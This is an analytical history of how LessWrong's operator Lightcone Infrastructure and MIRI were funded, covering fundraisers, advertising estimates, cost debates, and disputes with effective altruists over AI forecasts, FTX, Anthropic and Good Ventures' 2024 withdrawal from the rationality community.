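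The grant shows that EA had not completely withdrawn from LessWrong, since at least one group of EA grantmakers still wanted to fund it two years after Open Philanthropy's last grant. But if Habryka is right about those grantmakers' successors, LessWrong could lose this support even if nobody's opinion of the site's quality changes.

### The fundraiser of 2024–25

Lightcone asked for $3 million in its 2024 appeal because it owed two $1 million mortgage payments on Lighthaven instead of the usual one. It had put off the earlier payment after FTX collapsed. Habryka expected Lightcone to need about $2 million a year after that.

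An earlier attempt on Manifund had shown how hard it would be to raise such sums from small donations. Habryka sought $1 million there and had raised $82,005 about a year later. One of the larger gifts was $5,000 from Austin Chen of Manifund, who thought LessWrong and Lighthaven were worth about $200 a month to him and paid for the two years he had already used them.

The main fundraiser did far better, raising just over $2 million, but still fell about $1 million short. About 600 people gave an average of a little over $3,000 each. Lightcone planned to make the late payment by borrowing against a house it owned next to Lighthaven, but in mid-2025 SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund provided enough to cover the payment without a loan.

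Lightcone Infrastructure says it received about $3.1 million in donations over the whole year, nearly the same as its spending minus income from Lighthaven. Roughly two-thirds of the donations came from the fundraiser, and most of the remaining $1.1 million probably came from the two institutions. Lightcone's readers had therefore become its main source of money within two years of Open Philanthropy's last grant, but they had not given enough to cover its obligations alone.

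### The fundraiser of 2025–26

In December 2025 Lightcone wanted to raise $3 million. It needed $2 million to continue as before and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. With only $1.4 million, it would have had to mortgage the house next door to Lighthaven, which would have cost about $70,000 a year in interest and made the house less useful for Lighthaven's guests.

SFF offered to match 12.5% of the first $2.6 million in donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but Tallinn's advance halved the rate.

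In June 2026, the donation page showed a total of $1,457,155, which was enough for Lightcone to stay open but about $540,000 less than it needed for a normal year. It is unclear from the page whether the total includes SFF's match. If it doesn't, the match would bring the total to about $1.64 million. The total could also be missing one or two large donations, because Lightcone asked people making large cryptocurrency gifts to contact it directly to avoid the donation site's fee. LessWrong was still publishing in November 2026, which is consistent with any of these totals.

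The fundraiser also showed how individual donors can influence an organization. One person who had given $100,000 the year before gave nothing, partly out of doubts about Lightcone's newer projects, which included the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report by other writers on how to reform the Democratic Party. Another donor and their spouse gave $100,000, which they remembered as twice their previous gift. The net loss was about $50,000, which Lightcone could absorb and which was far smaller than the millions it lost at once when it lost Open Philanthropy.

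Lightcone now must raise about $2 million in donations a year, and it opened its last two appeals near the end of the year. It will probably need another this winter unless a large donor appears. The most obvious candidates are employees of Anthropic, now that it is a public company. In the comments on the 2025 appeal, a reader asked whether a few Anthropic employees might soon cover most of Lightcone's needs. Habryka answered that he did not want more than about 40% to 50% of the money to come from people at the leading AI companies, though he would exempt DeepMind's safety staff from this limit.

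His reason was that people in one social circle tend to change their minds together. If Lightcone relied on them and then criticized their employers, they might all stop giving, and Lightcone's staff would know this when deciding what to write. Another commenter thought twenty argumentative employees would be safer funders than one foundation. Habryka agreed, but said he "pretty intensely" regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy. The limit is only an intention, and Lightcone would find it hard to keep with only a month's money left.

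### Why advertising can't pay for LessWrong

LessWrong carries no advertisements. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated in 2024 that they would bring in about $40,000 a year, based on about 20 million annual page views and the roughly $2 per thousand views that Google's advertising service pays for an audience like LessWrong's. The site cost more than $1 million a year, so it would need about $50 per thousand views, 25 times the estimated rate, to cover its costs.

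Habryka checked the result against YouTube. LessWrong's readers spent 12 million minutes a year on the site. If they saw one advertisement every six minutes, at $15 per thousand advertisements shown, LessWrong would earn $30,000 a year. Sponsorships might double or triple that.

The $40,000 estimate is much more realistic than the figures that come from comparing LessWrong with social networks. Habryka put the site's active users at between 3,000 and 30,000. They would bring in $75,000 to $750,000 a year at Reddit's revenue per user, and up to $6 million at Facebook's. But those companies have huge sales operations and know a great deal about what their users buy, so a forum with a few thousand regulars can't sell advertising on the same terms.

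At the same rate, the extra traffic in 2025 would add only $4,000, and some of the visitors are AI agents, which advertisers have little reason to pay to reach.

Habryka also calculated that attracting LessWrong's readers through paid advertising would cost between $4 million and $40 million. The estimate gives some indication of how valuable the audience might be to someone trying to spread ideas, but LessWrong could not collect that money.

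### Whether the site could run for less

Several critics think LessWrong needs much less money than Lightcone spends on it. One commented on the 2025 appeal that frugal operators could run a website of this size for a tenth or even a hundredth of the cost, and that Lightcone had chosen its demanding style of moderation. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, a post by Mikhail Samin, who once gave Lightcone $50, also argues that the site costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. Habryka replied to an earlier version of the post that many of its claims about him and Lightcone were false.

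The critics are right that keeping the pages online is cheap, but nearly all the money goes to people who write software and moderate. The budget in the Manifund application included $1.4 million for LessWrong and related online work, with $1.3 million for staff and $100,000 for hosting and software. A tenth of that would pay for the servers and about one part-time employee, while a hundredth would not cover the servers.

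Habryka's defense is that a forum without such people dies. He wrote that online forums have been losing users to social media for decades and that no ready-made software does what LessWrong does. LessWrong itself nearly died when nobody was looking after it, which supports his claim, but that is only one case, and a forum can also decline because its best writers leave. Moderation has become harder since then. New content more than tripled in 2025, much of it written by AI against the site's rules. A new screening system saved the moderators about 40% of their time but did not keep up with the growth.

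The case for so much programming is weaker. Rebuilding the site's internal code in 2025 took eight months of staff time, which at Lightcone's average cost per employee is about $155,000. Habryka admitted his staff disagreed about whether it was worth it. One benefit he gave was that AI coding agents can now work with the code more easily, and as those agents improve, LessWrong should need fewer hours from human programmers. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, rated LessWrong highly but suspected that extra money did less there than at many other groups, because its users write most of the content.

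Another commenter proposed cutting Lightcone's salaries in half. The six core staff cost $1.4 million a year, or about $230,000 each including payroll costs, and Lightcone aims to pay staff around 70% of what they could earn in industry. If it halved the staff budget for LessWrong, through lower pay or fewer people, the site would cost about $750,000 before overhead. Advertising would still cover only about a twentieth of that, but 600 donors could cover it by giving $1,250 each, well under half of what donors gave on average in the first fundraiser.

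Lightcone doesn't currently offer readers a way to support LessWrong alone. Habryka compared this to buying shares in Google because you like DeepMind. He said that earmarking gifts for the site would change nothing if they totaled less than Lightcone already planned to spend on it. He also wants to remain free to start new projects. LessWrong's readers could therefore probably keep a smaller version of the site going without any institutional funder, but only if Lightcone or a successor were willing to run it.

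## Public disputes over AI strategy and the FTX collapse

Staff at MIRI and Lightcone have publicly criticized EA's largest funder and EA's best-known leaders, sometimes while that funder was paying them. Since 2021 they have argued with effective altruists about when powerful AI will arrive, who was to blame for the fraud at FTX, and whether people worried about AI should help companies build it.

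### Open Philanthropy's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation was needed to train such a system, so she made several guesses based on biology and called them anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain, another from all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. She weighted and combined these guesses, then projected when developers' computing power would reach the required amount as budgets rose, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved.

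Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Open Philanthropy called her report informal, but Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the report was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation that starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake. He argued that brains and AIs use computation differently, so the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount an AI needs. He expected researchers to reach general AI by a method her calculation left out, and probably sooner than she thought. He also noted that forecasters tend to place AI about thirty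 years away, as Cotra's median did.

Karnofsky answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the estimate. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force. If somebody found a cheaper method first, AI would come earlier, so her date was a rough upper limit. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of AI between 2010 and 2020 looked impressive next to the common view that AI was nowhere close, so the comparison didn't embarrass him.

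The reply was weakened by the fact that Cotra had also written that readers should treat her figures as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's own median was even later, around 2060. Yudkowsky's position was also weak, because he doubted that brute force would work at all and suspected that a much larger version of the language models of the time would stall not far beyond GPT-3.

Alexander returned to the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that Cotra had been right about much of what her critics disputed. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centers, and no new approach has replaced deep learning. Her date was wrong mostly because she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her main evidence was a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed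 to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she expected slower progress on harder problems, but later research found that progress on them was faster.

Small differences in yearly growth can move a forecast by years. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective computing power, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow about 3.6 times a year. It actually grew 10.7 times a year. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When John Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

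Yudkowsky was therefore right that Open Philanthropy's forecast gave too late a date, but so far he has been wrong about the reason. Open Philanthropy's method has held up better than the date it produced.

According to Alexander, most forecasts in 2026 range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. People who expect a later date tend to think the current approach to AI will fail, the opposite of what Cotra assumed. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own estimate earlier, to 2040.

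### FTX and the Lightcone Offices

The argument over FTX was more personal. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, had introduced Sam Bankman-Fried to the movement and advised the FTX Future Fund. After the FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022, investigators found that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had misused customers' money. According to MacAskill, more than a million people lost money.

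The critics' best evidence is that EA leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a *Time* magazine investigation, MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky received several warnings about his ethics in 2018 and 2019. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations.

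Habryka thought FTX was an extreme case of behavior common in effective altruism. He accused effective altruists of being lax about honesty and of pursuing aggressive plans based on naive calculations about consequences. He had begun to doubt the movement before the collapse, writing in October 2022 that much of the work to recruit people into AI safety and EA might be making the world worse, because it got people excited about building AI and drew talent into the companies racing to do so. He included some of his own work, such as making LessWrong look more respectable, which he feared had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there.

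In March 2023 Lightcone acted on these doubts by closing the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on AI safety, EA and rationality. It had opened in August 2021, and an estimated 500 to 600 people had used it, including guests. Three organizations had their main offices there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone had planned to move everyone to the hotel that became Lighthaven, but Habryka decided against it. He said the offices had made sense only if the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer believed it was.

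His colleague Ben Pace gave further reasons. People in good standing in the EA world got in, and one sign of good standing was major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace wrote that this had dominated his choices over the previous year, even though he increasingly doubted that the people it brought in cared about ethics or had done great work. So EA funders had been shaping a rationalist institution through their reputation as well as their grants, and Lightcone could stop this only by changing whom it served.

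Some of Pace's reasons for closing the offices had nothing to do with EA. Running two sites would have taken up his time, the rent was about 50% higher than it needed to be, and few new collaborations had started in the building. Lightcone might have closed the offices eventually even if FTX had survived.

MacAskill accepted part of the criticism almost at once. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that he had thought worries about people misusing EA ideas were speculative and unlikely, and that "I was probably wrong". He gave a fuller answer on the EA Forum in the spring of 2024. He said that he had been too trusting, that a "crazy halo effect" had surrounded Bankman-Fried, and that many people had wrongly concluded that the misgivings of 2018 were mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured since. But he doubted that passing on opinions about Bankman-Fried's character would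 have helped much. He thought it would have been far more useful to know that FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer. He also regretted being a charity trustee, an adviser to the fund and EA's best-known advocate at the same time, because the first two roles kept him from speaking freely after the collapse.

This is a reasonable explanation of how people missed the fraud, but it doesn't address Kagan's complaint about what happened afterwards. In the comments on Kagan's post, MIRI's Rob Bensinger was still trying to get somebody to do a thorough public review, and he asked Habryka what had prevented one.

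Rationalists also disagreed among themselves. In *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that effective altruism was not to blame. If Bankman-Fried had called himself a fan of the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik and given $140 million to causes from her books, he wrote, nobody would hold her readers responsible. He added that customers trusted FTX because it advertised audited accounts, and that it spent more than $140 million on naming rights in e-sports. His argument is persuasive about the customers, but the comparison doesn't help explain why people inside the movement had trusted Bankman-Fried, which was mostly what Habryka and Kagan were asking.

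Lightcone had itself accepted FTX money in 2022. One effective altruist replied to the announcement about the offices that EA's older work on global poverty and farm animals had done obvious good. The commenter added that, by Habryka's own reasoning, the rationalists' largest effect on the world might have been to speed up AI. Habryka withdrew some of his criticisms of how MacAskill had led the Centre for Effective Altruism after the two compared their accounts and agreed that people working under MacAskill had lied to both of them.

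### Helping to build AI

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. According to Bensinger, MIRI had privately expressed doubts about OpenAI. He says people told MIRI that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was untrustworthy and that it should therefore support Sam Altman and Elon Musk's project. OpenAI was then a nonprofit short of cash, its founders talked openly about extinction, and a donor could get a board seat. Bensinger now calls the grant a disaster.

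The case for the grant was that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, so it was better to have a cautious person involved than none. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. The board had much less power in practice than it had formally, which favors Bensinger's view of the grant. It is harder to show that OpenAI would have developed differently without the money.

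Effective altruists have much closer ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested early, and Amodei, the company's chief executive, once advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, according to Carlsmith's farewell post. Habryka estimates that about 55% of the AI safety talent in effective altruism works at Anthropic, weighting people by how talented he considers them, but others doubt the figure.

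In 2023 Habryka described Anthropic's plan as becoming a leading AI company and then being more careful than the others. He wrote that the plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that he was only slightly better at judging their character than he had been at judging the character of FTX's leaders.

The argument resumed in the spring of 2026. Bensinger wrote on X that EA had been a major early source of money and staff for two leading AI companies. He also accused Amodei and a group around Open Philanthropy of playing down the danger to protect their influence. Alexander replied that they had not played it down. Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Karnofsky had said that if everyone shared his views, they would probably pause AI development. Alexander argued that without Anthropic, less careful companies would be leading the field, and most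 of the safety researchers now working inside AI companies would not be there. He also argued that delaying AI by a couple of years would gain little if the world recognized the danger equally late.

Bensinger replied that Alexander was relying on a few striking quotations. He wanted to judge Anthropic by its average public statement, with more weight on the ones it tried hardest to publicize. By that standard, he thought, it sounded like a normal company with a good safety department. Amodei had given his 25% figure when asked in an interview, but had told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant". Bensinger's test is fair, and Alexander's quotations can't meet it, but nobody in the exchange had counted the statements.

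Alexander also directed the charge back at MIRI, saying it had introduced DeepMind to its funders and helped get Altman and Musk interested in AI. Reviewers of MIRI's book had made a similar point. Transformer's *Book Review* blamed Thiel's investment in DeepMind for helping to launch the race and quoted Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Bensinger calls this a myth that spread because it is funny, and doubts that MIRI brought powerful AI any closer overall. Even if he is wrong, MIRI's past mistakes would not excuse Anthropic's conduct.

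Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought both men had the facts wrong. He said Bensinger had treated two groups with different beliefs as one. Open Philanthropy's AI researchers had worried openly about losing control of AI for years, while Amodei considered it unlikely, a view Shlegeris found indefensible. Bensinger apologized for conflating the two groups. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, but they still disagreed about Anthropic.

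Alexander, a rationalist and a donor to Lightcone, defended Anthropic and Open Philanthropy against MIRI, so the sides in this dispute don't match the rationalist and effective altruist movements.

### Effective altruists on MIRI's book

When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, MacAskill wrote on X that he found its arguments disappointing. He thought the book skipped the most important period, when AI systems would be about as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. In his view, researchers could use those systems to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on. He considered a worldwide ban extremely unlikely, and thought a badly designed one might let slower companies catch up, leaving more competitors when development resumed.

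In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger answered that gradual progress would not help enough. He compared it to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, which would improve their chances only slightly. Even on MacAskill's assumptions, he put the chance of ruin at at least 10%, and he argued that nobody would put their family on a plane with that chance of crashing.

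Bensinger also thought MacAskill was asking governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill denied this. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill*, he estimated the risk of AI takeover at 1% to 10%, called the present situation crazy, and said he wanted to try everything that might help, including ways to slow development later. Habryka and Shlegeris both told Bensinger that he had misread the review, though Habryka thought MacAskill had been far too dismissive of the book's proposals. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident.

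Once they had cleared this up, MacAskill and Bensinger mainly disagreed about certainty. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that years of further work, with help from capable AI, would make no real difference without a global ban. Bensinger had no strong answer. His reasoning supports treating a 10% risk as an emergency, but the book claims that disaster is close to certain.

Other reviewers from the same circles were divided. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris called the first two parts the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but rejected the book's thesis and recommendations. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier complained that most of the argument dated from 2005 to 2008 and ignored the large research field that had grown since. MIRI's Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), and Collier answered in the comments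 that MIRI's case still needs some sudden jump in AI's abilities. Bensinger disputes that too, because in the book's own disaster story AI progress is gradual and stalls for a while at about human level.

Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected that the book presented doom as inevitable. He cited forecasters and AI researchers who in 2022 had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.4% to 3%. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that the book says several times that people can prevent the disaster by not building the technology. They also found his view worrying because he sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

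Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) noted that both camps believe their own message is more persuasive as well as more accurate. As evidence, MacAskill described trying to persuade somebody rich enough to double the money going to AI safety. The person associated the cause with stopping AI, thought that was a dumb idea and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill suspected that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was a large part of the reason. If so, MIRI's bluntness may have cost other AI safety groups a great deal of money. But this is one conversation, MacAskill was guessing at the cause, and nobody has counted the donors whom the same bluntness attracted.

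### What the criticism cost the critics

The timing of the grants doesn't show that Open Philanthropy punished its critics. Yudkowsky attacked the forecast just as MIRI's last general grant was running out, and Open Philanthropy didn't renew it, but MIRI's failed research program and the donations it received in cryptocurrency could explain the decision equally well. Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $2.96 million in 2023, the year Habryka published his criticism, though part of that was an exit grant. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million a few months after MIRI's book appeared and EA leaders criticized it.

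Lightcone's case is especially hard to interpret because the same doubts led Habryka both to criticize EA and to stop doing work that EA funders wanted. Open Philanthropy could have reduced its support because of what he said, because he had closed the offices, or because of the reputational concerns that led Good Ventures to withdraw from the rationality community in 2024.

Outsiders would also need to know whether Open Philanthropy's staff or its donors turned a grant down. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* explained that Good Ventures used to approve nearly everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so a refusal meant that the staff preferred other grants. That is no longer a safe assumption, because the staff may like a project that the donors won't fund. The most useful evidence would be the staff's private ratings of MIRI and Lightcone before and after each dispute, and any reasons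 the donors gave for saying no. If the ratings stayed high but the grants stopped, while similar groups that had kept quiet were still funded, the two groups' criticism would be a likely cause of the refusals.

Those records would miss criticism that people never published. Habryka wrote in October 2022 that several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation. The posts' subjects included how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment. None of the people who complained had argued against the posts in the comments, and he thought their requests were mostly about reputation. He didn't say whether any of the requests came from a funder.

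## Good Ventures stops funding the rationality community, 2024

In June 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna stopped paying for work on the rationality community. Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer recommend a grant to Lightcone, even if they thought well of it. Moskovitz then spent hours on the EA Forum answering questions about the decision, so outsiders know far more about his reasons than about why MIRI's grants had ended a few years earlier.

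### The unpublished list

Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not list. They made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures had taken on so many new areas in a couple of years that its leaders could not keep up with them all. It had already told the affected grantees, and it wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

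Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, reported the decision on the EA Forum on June 14 and apologized to the grantees for the surprise. He named only one area that Good Ventures would not fund, research on whether "digital minds", such as future AI systems, could deserve moral consideration. One commenter listed others, including wild animals and invertebrates such as shrimp. Habryka had learned of the decision from an email and from other people, and Moskovitz's replies to him confirmed that Good Ventures would also stop funding the rationality community. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in lukeprog's quick takes that Good Ventures had told the staff some time before that it was probably the wrong funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI policy.

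Effective altruists lost funding too. The research group Rethink Priorities lost its main support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to pay for the insect research through 2026, but Rethink Priorities was still looking for donors for the rest. Two donors dropped several unusual causes and many people in EA objected, so this was not a case of effective altruists cutting off the rationalists.

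### What the staff could no longer fund

Good Ventures had previously approved nearly everything the staff recommended, but now it ruled out whole areas. The staff had to turn down projects in those areas even when they considered them excellent.

Habryka offered to bet that most of the staff would say in a survey that they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial". He disputed only Habryka's claim that the change was "huge", which he said was a judgment call.

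The staff had recent evidence in Lightcone's favor. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people working on catastrophic risks to pick the programs and people that had helped them most. LessWrong got about 40 mentions, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, and Lightcone's other projects got 15. The career charity 80,000 Hours got 125, but its annual budget was about $6 million, compared with Lightcone's $2.3 million. Lightcone therefore got about 24 mentions per million dollars of annual budget, and 80,000 Hours got about 21. Like the 2020 survey, this one provides little information about any harm the programs did.

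In a comment on Lightcone's 2024 fundraising appeal, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy wrote that because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, and he was "not sure where we would have landed". He praised LessWrong and wrote that donors who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably rank Lightcone among their best options. His praise is more convincing because he said he felt no personal debt to LessWrong.

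Rose's comment confirms that the donors' decision stopped the process, but not that Lightcone would otherwise have received a grant. Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding everything except LessWrong in 2023, and it is unclear whether the staff or the donors wanted that. One anonymous commenter on Berger's post, who had talked to people close to Open Philanthropy's leaders, suspected that some of the leaders also wanted to drop the areas. If so, the staff were less constrained than Lightcone believes.

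### The argument between Habryka and Moskovitz

(Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so the site now shows his comments as anonymous. A saved copy of his profile has several of them under his name, and others are recognizable because people replied to "Dustin" or because he wrote about his own foundation.)

Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that the donors did not think the areas were valuable, and that they wanted to avoid harm to their reputations and the other problems that come with backing "weird" work. Moskovitz replied that he considered all the areas valuable in expectation. He called the second guess "basically right", except that he was worried about EA's reputation as well as his own. He later withdrew this answer because readers kept thinking it was only about publicity.

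Moskovitz wrote that "PR risk" was an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame", because controversial grants also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of to spare than money. He put up with his anxiety about retaliation for his political work because he believed in that work. He did not feel the same about insect welfare. After years of thinking about it, he was still not convinced that the money would do more for insects than for chickens, cows or pigs. Grants in areas like this were small, but the number of such areas kept growing.

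One commenter pointed out that hostile articles about EA had mostly been about FTX and AI risk, and that Good Ventures would keep funding work on AI risk. The areas it was leaving had attracted little bad press. Moskovitz expected the attacks to continue but thought that doing less would bring fewer of them. The exchange supports his claim that publicity was not his only concern, since someone concerned only with publicity would have first cut the causes that drew the most bad press.

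Habryka's main objection was that Lightcone could no longer get a grant even though it worked on AI safety, which was still one of Good Ventures' priorities. He argued that this went beyond choosing fewer priorities, and called it a "blacklist" of certain methods, associations and conclusions. He wanted someone to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, and suggested that Moskovitz either do this himself or leave it to Open Philanthropy.

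Moskovitz answered that he had no time to do it himself and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. He had first tried to remove individual grants that bothered him, but he couldn't tell which grants he would later regret when he approved them, so he needed "broad strokes". He preferred to miss some good opportunities. Even if funding the community did more good than harm on average, he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

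Habryka seems to have been right about the kind of policy this was, and Moskovitz largely conceded this. Under such a policy, Lightcone can't regain its funding by doing better work, because the donors are no longer judging it on its work. Lightcone would have to change whom it associates with, or the donors would have to change their minds about the community.

Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about other donors. Habryka argued that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb had come to AI safety because of the strange questions that places like MIRI, LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were willing to study. He expected fewer people like them to get involved if Good Ventures stopped funding such work. Moskovitz doubted that the three had needed Open Philanthropy's help to become interested, and thought a less odd movement might have attracted many more donors. He suggested that Habryka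 treat the withdrawal as evidence of how the ideas looked to people Habryka wanted to persuade.

The dates support Moskovitz on the narrower point. Tallinn was giving to MIRI by the end of 2010 and McCaleb by January 2014, while Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. But Tallinn and McCaleb gave to MIRI, one of the odd organizations on Habryka's list, when few conventional donors would. Habryka's prediction is harder to check because nobody can identify the donors who might have appeared. Tallinn, at least, was still supporting Lightcone through SFF in 2025.

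Another commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker with a large sum, so that it could tell critics it no longer controlled the money. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but Open Philanthropy's staff told him that critics would blame him anyway. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that supported Boudin years later.

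Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but said it would still diversify the field's funding. He had argued for one many times over the years, but thought it was now too late. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if nobody attracted other large donors.

### Whether criticism played a part

During the exchange, Habryka publicly told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were probably "quite bad for the world", which few people seeking a donor's money would do. Good Ventures had made its decision by then, and Moskovitz did not give Habryka's hostility as a reason for it. He joked about the hostility, and wrote that he had long taken for granted that he would not live up to Habryka's values and was trying to get back to his own.

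Criticism in general was one of the burdens Moskovitz wanted to reduce. He said he was explaining less and funding fewer areas to give people less to attack. He meant effective altruists, who argued over every boundary he drew, both in public and in private messages. This is the best available evidence that criticism affected his giving, though it doesn't single out Lightcone. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that the decision was making people at Open Philanthropy more cautious about what they said. He said he had not intended this and would try to limit it.

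### Decoupling and the Manifest conference

Moskovitz objected to how rationalists practiced "decoupling", which means judging an idea or a person's work on one subject separately from everything else about that person. A decoupler might read a good paper on forecasting and ignore its author's offensive views on race. Moskovitz agreed with the principle, but he thought it had become a "purity test" in which rationalists welcomed people with extreme opinions as long as one of their unpopular views was true. If rationalists wanted to run their community this way, he wrote, they should look for funders who believed in it.

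Habryka replied that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected, but wouldn't dismiss someone on one topic because of a shunned opinion on another. He also thought that people who run forums have to let in people they find despicable, as he did on LessWrong, so that readers can make up their own minds. Moskovitz did not want to see someone he loathed speaking in public and then "discover I paid for the platform".

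The best-known example of the problem became public that same week. In June 2024, Lighthaven hosted Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. On June 16 the *Guardian* reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism, according to an excerpt that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. The newspaper tied this to FTX, whose administrators were demanding almost $5 million back from Lightcone.

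The *Guardian* article can't have caused the withdrawal, because Berger had announced it two days earlier and the grantees already knew. Richard Hanania, the speaker critics mentioned most, had apparently been at the 2023 event too, so Moskovitz could have formed his opinion well before the article.

Austin Chen of Manifund had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. In *Why so many racists at Manifest*, Chen (2024) took responsibility for his choices and defended them. He had looked for notable people with something interesting to say, which he thought mattered more than whether they had "skeletons in their closet". He found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful but valued his longer essays. Some months before the event, the organizers had worried that too many controversial guests would drive reasonable people away, so Chen tried to balance them with people who were "warm,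 kind and gracious". Visitors rated the festival 9.0 out of 10 on average when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend.

That average excludes people who did not attend. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank replied that he would normally love such an event but did not go because of guests like Hanania. A writer who had been on Hanania's podcast answered that Hanania belonged there because he promoted prediction markets and challenged his right-leaning readers on subjects such as factory farming and surrogacy. The writer preferred that the forecaster stay away if he would come only without Hanania. Decoupling therefore did not spare the organizers a choice about whom to exclude, because including Hanania kept the forecaster away.

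Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) called the *Guardian*'s reporting "truly lamentable journalism", and the newspaper had to correct an error. But a commenter on the EA Forum's *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties* complained that people were discussing almost nothing except the mistakes. Hardly anyone had disputed the charge that some speakers had ties to racists and eugenicists.

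It is also debatable how far Manifest was a rationalist event. Its advertised speakers included Yudkowsky and Soares, but also Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. One of Moskovitz's critics said that the festival was no more rationalist than EA and guessed that Open Philanthropy provided most of its money. The guess was wrong; one of the organizers has said that Open Philanthropy never funded it. But Open Philanthropy had funded Lightcone, which owned the venue. Moskovitz blamed rationalist norms for making room for speakers he objected to, even at events run by other people. He was also unhappy with effective altruists, adding that he could not choose EA's norms but could decide "whether I fuel it".

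### Moskovitz and effective altruism

Moskovitz has never been sure where he stands in the effective altruism movement, though outsiders often treat him as the public face of its funding. "People debate if I'm core I guess", he wrote in an earlier comment on the forum. Some time after the FTX collapse, he said that he, Tuna and two others had always decided together how much to spend on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. He shared effective altruists' aims and wanted to spend more on these risks, even without counting the value of future generations, because one large funder had disappeared and he now expected powerful AI sooner.

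Moskovitz, EA's largest donor, stopped funding the rationality community because he felt responsible for what grantees did with his money and could not separate himself from them. This departed from the EA principle of funding whatever does the most good, since he admitted that the community might be a good use of money. Habryka, a rationalist who has criticized EA for years, made the usual EA argument when he asked Moskovitz to look only at results, and Moskovitz rejected it.

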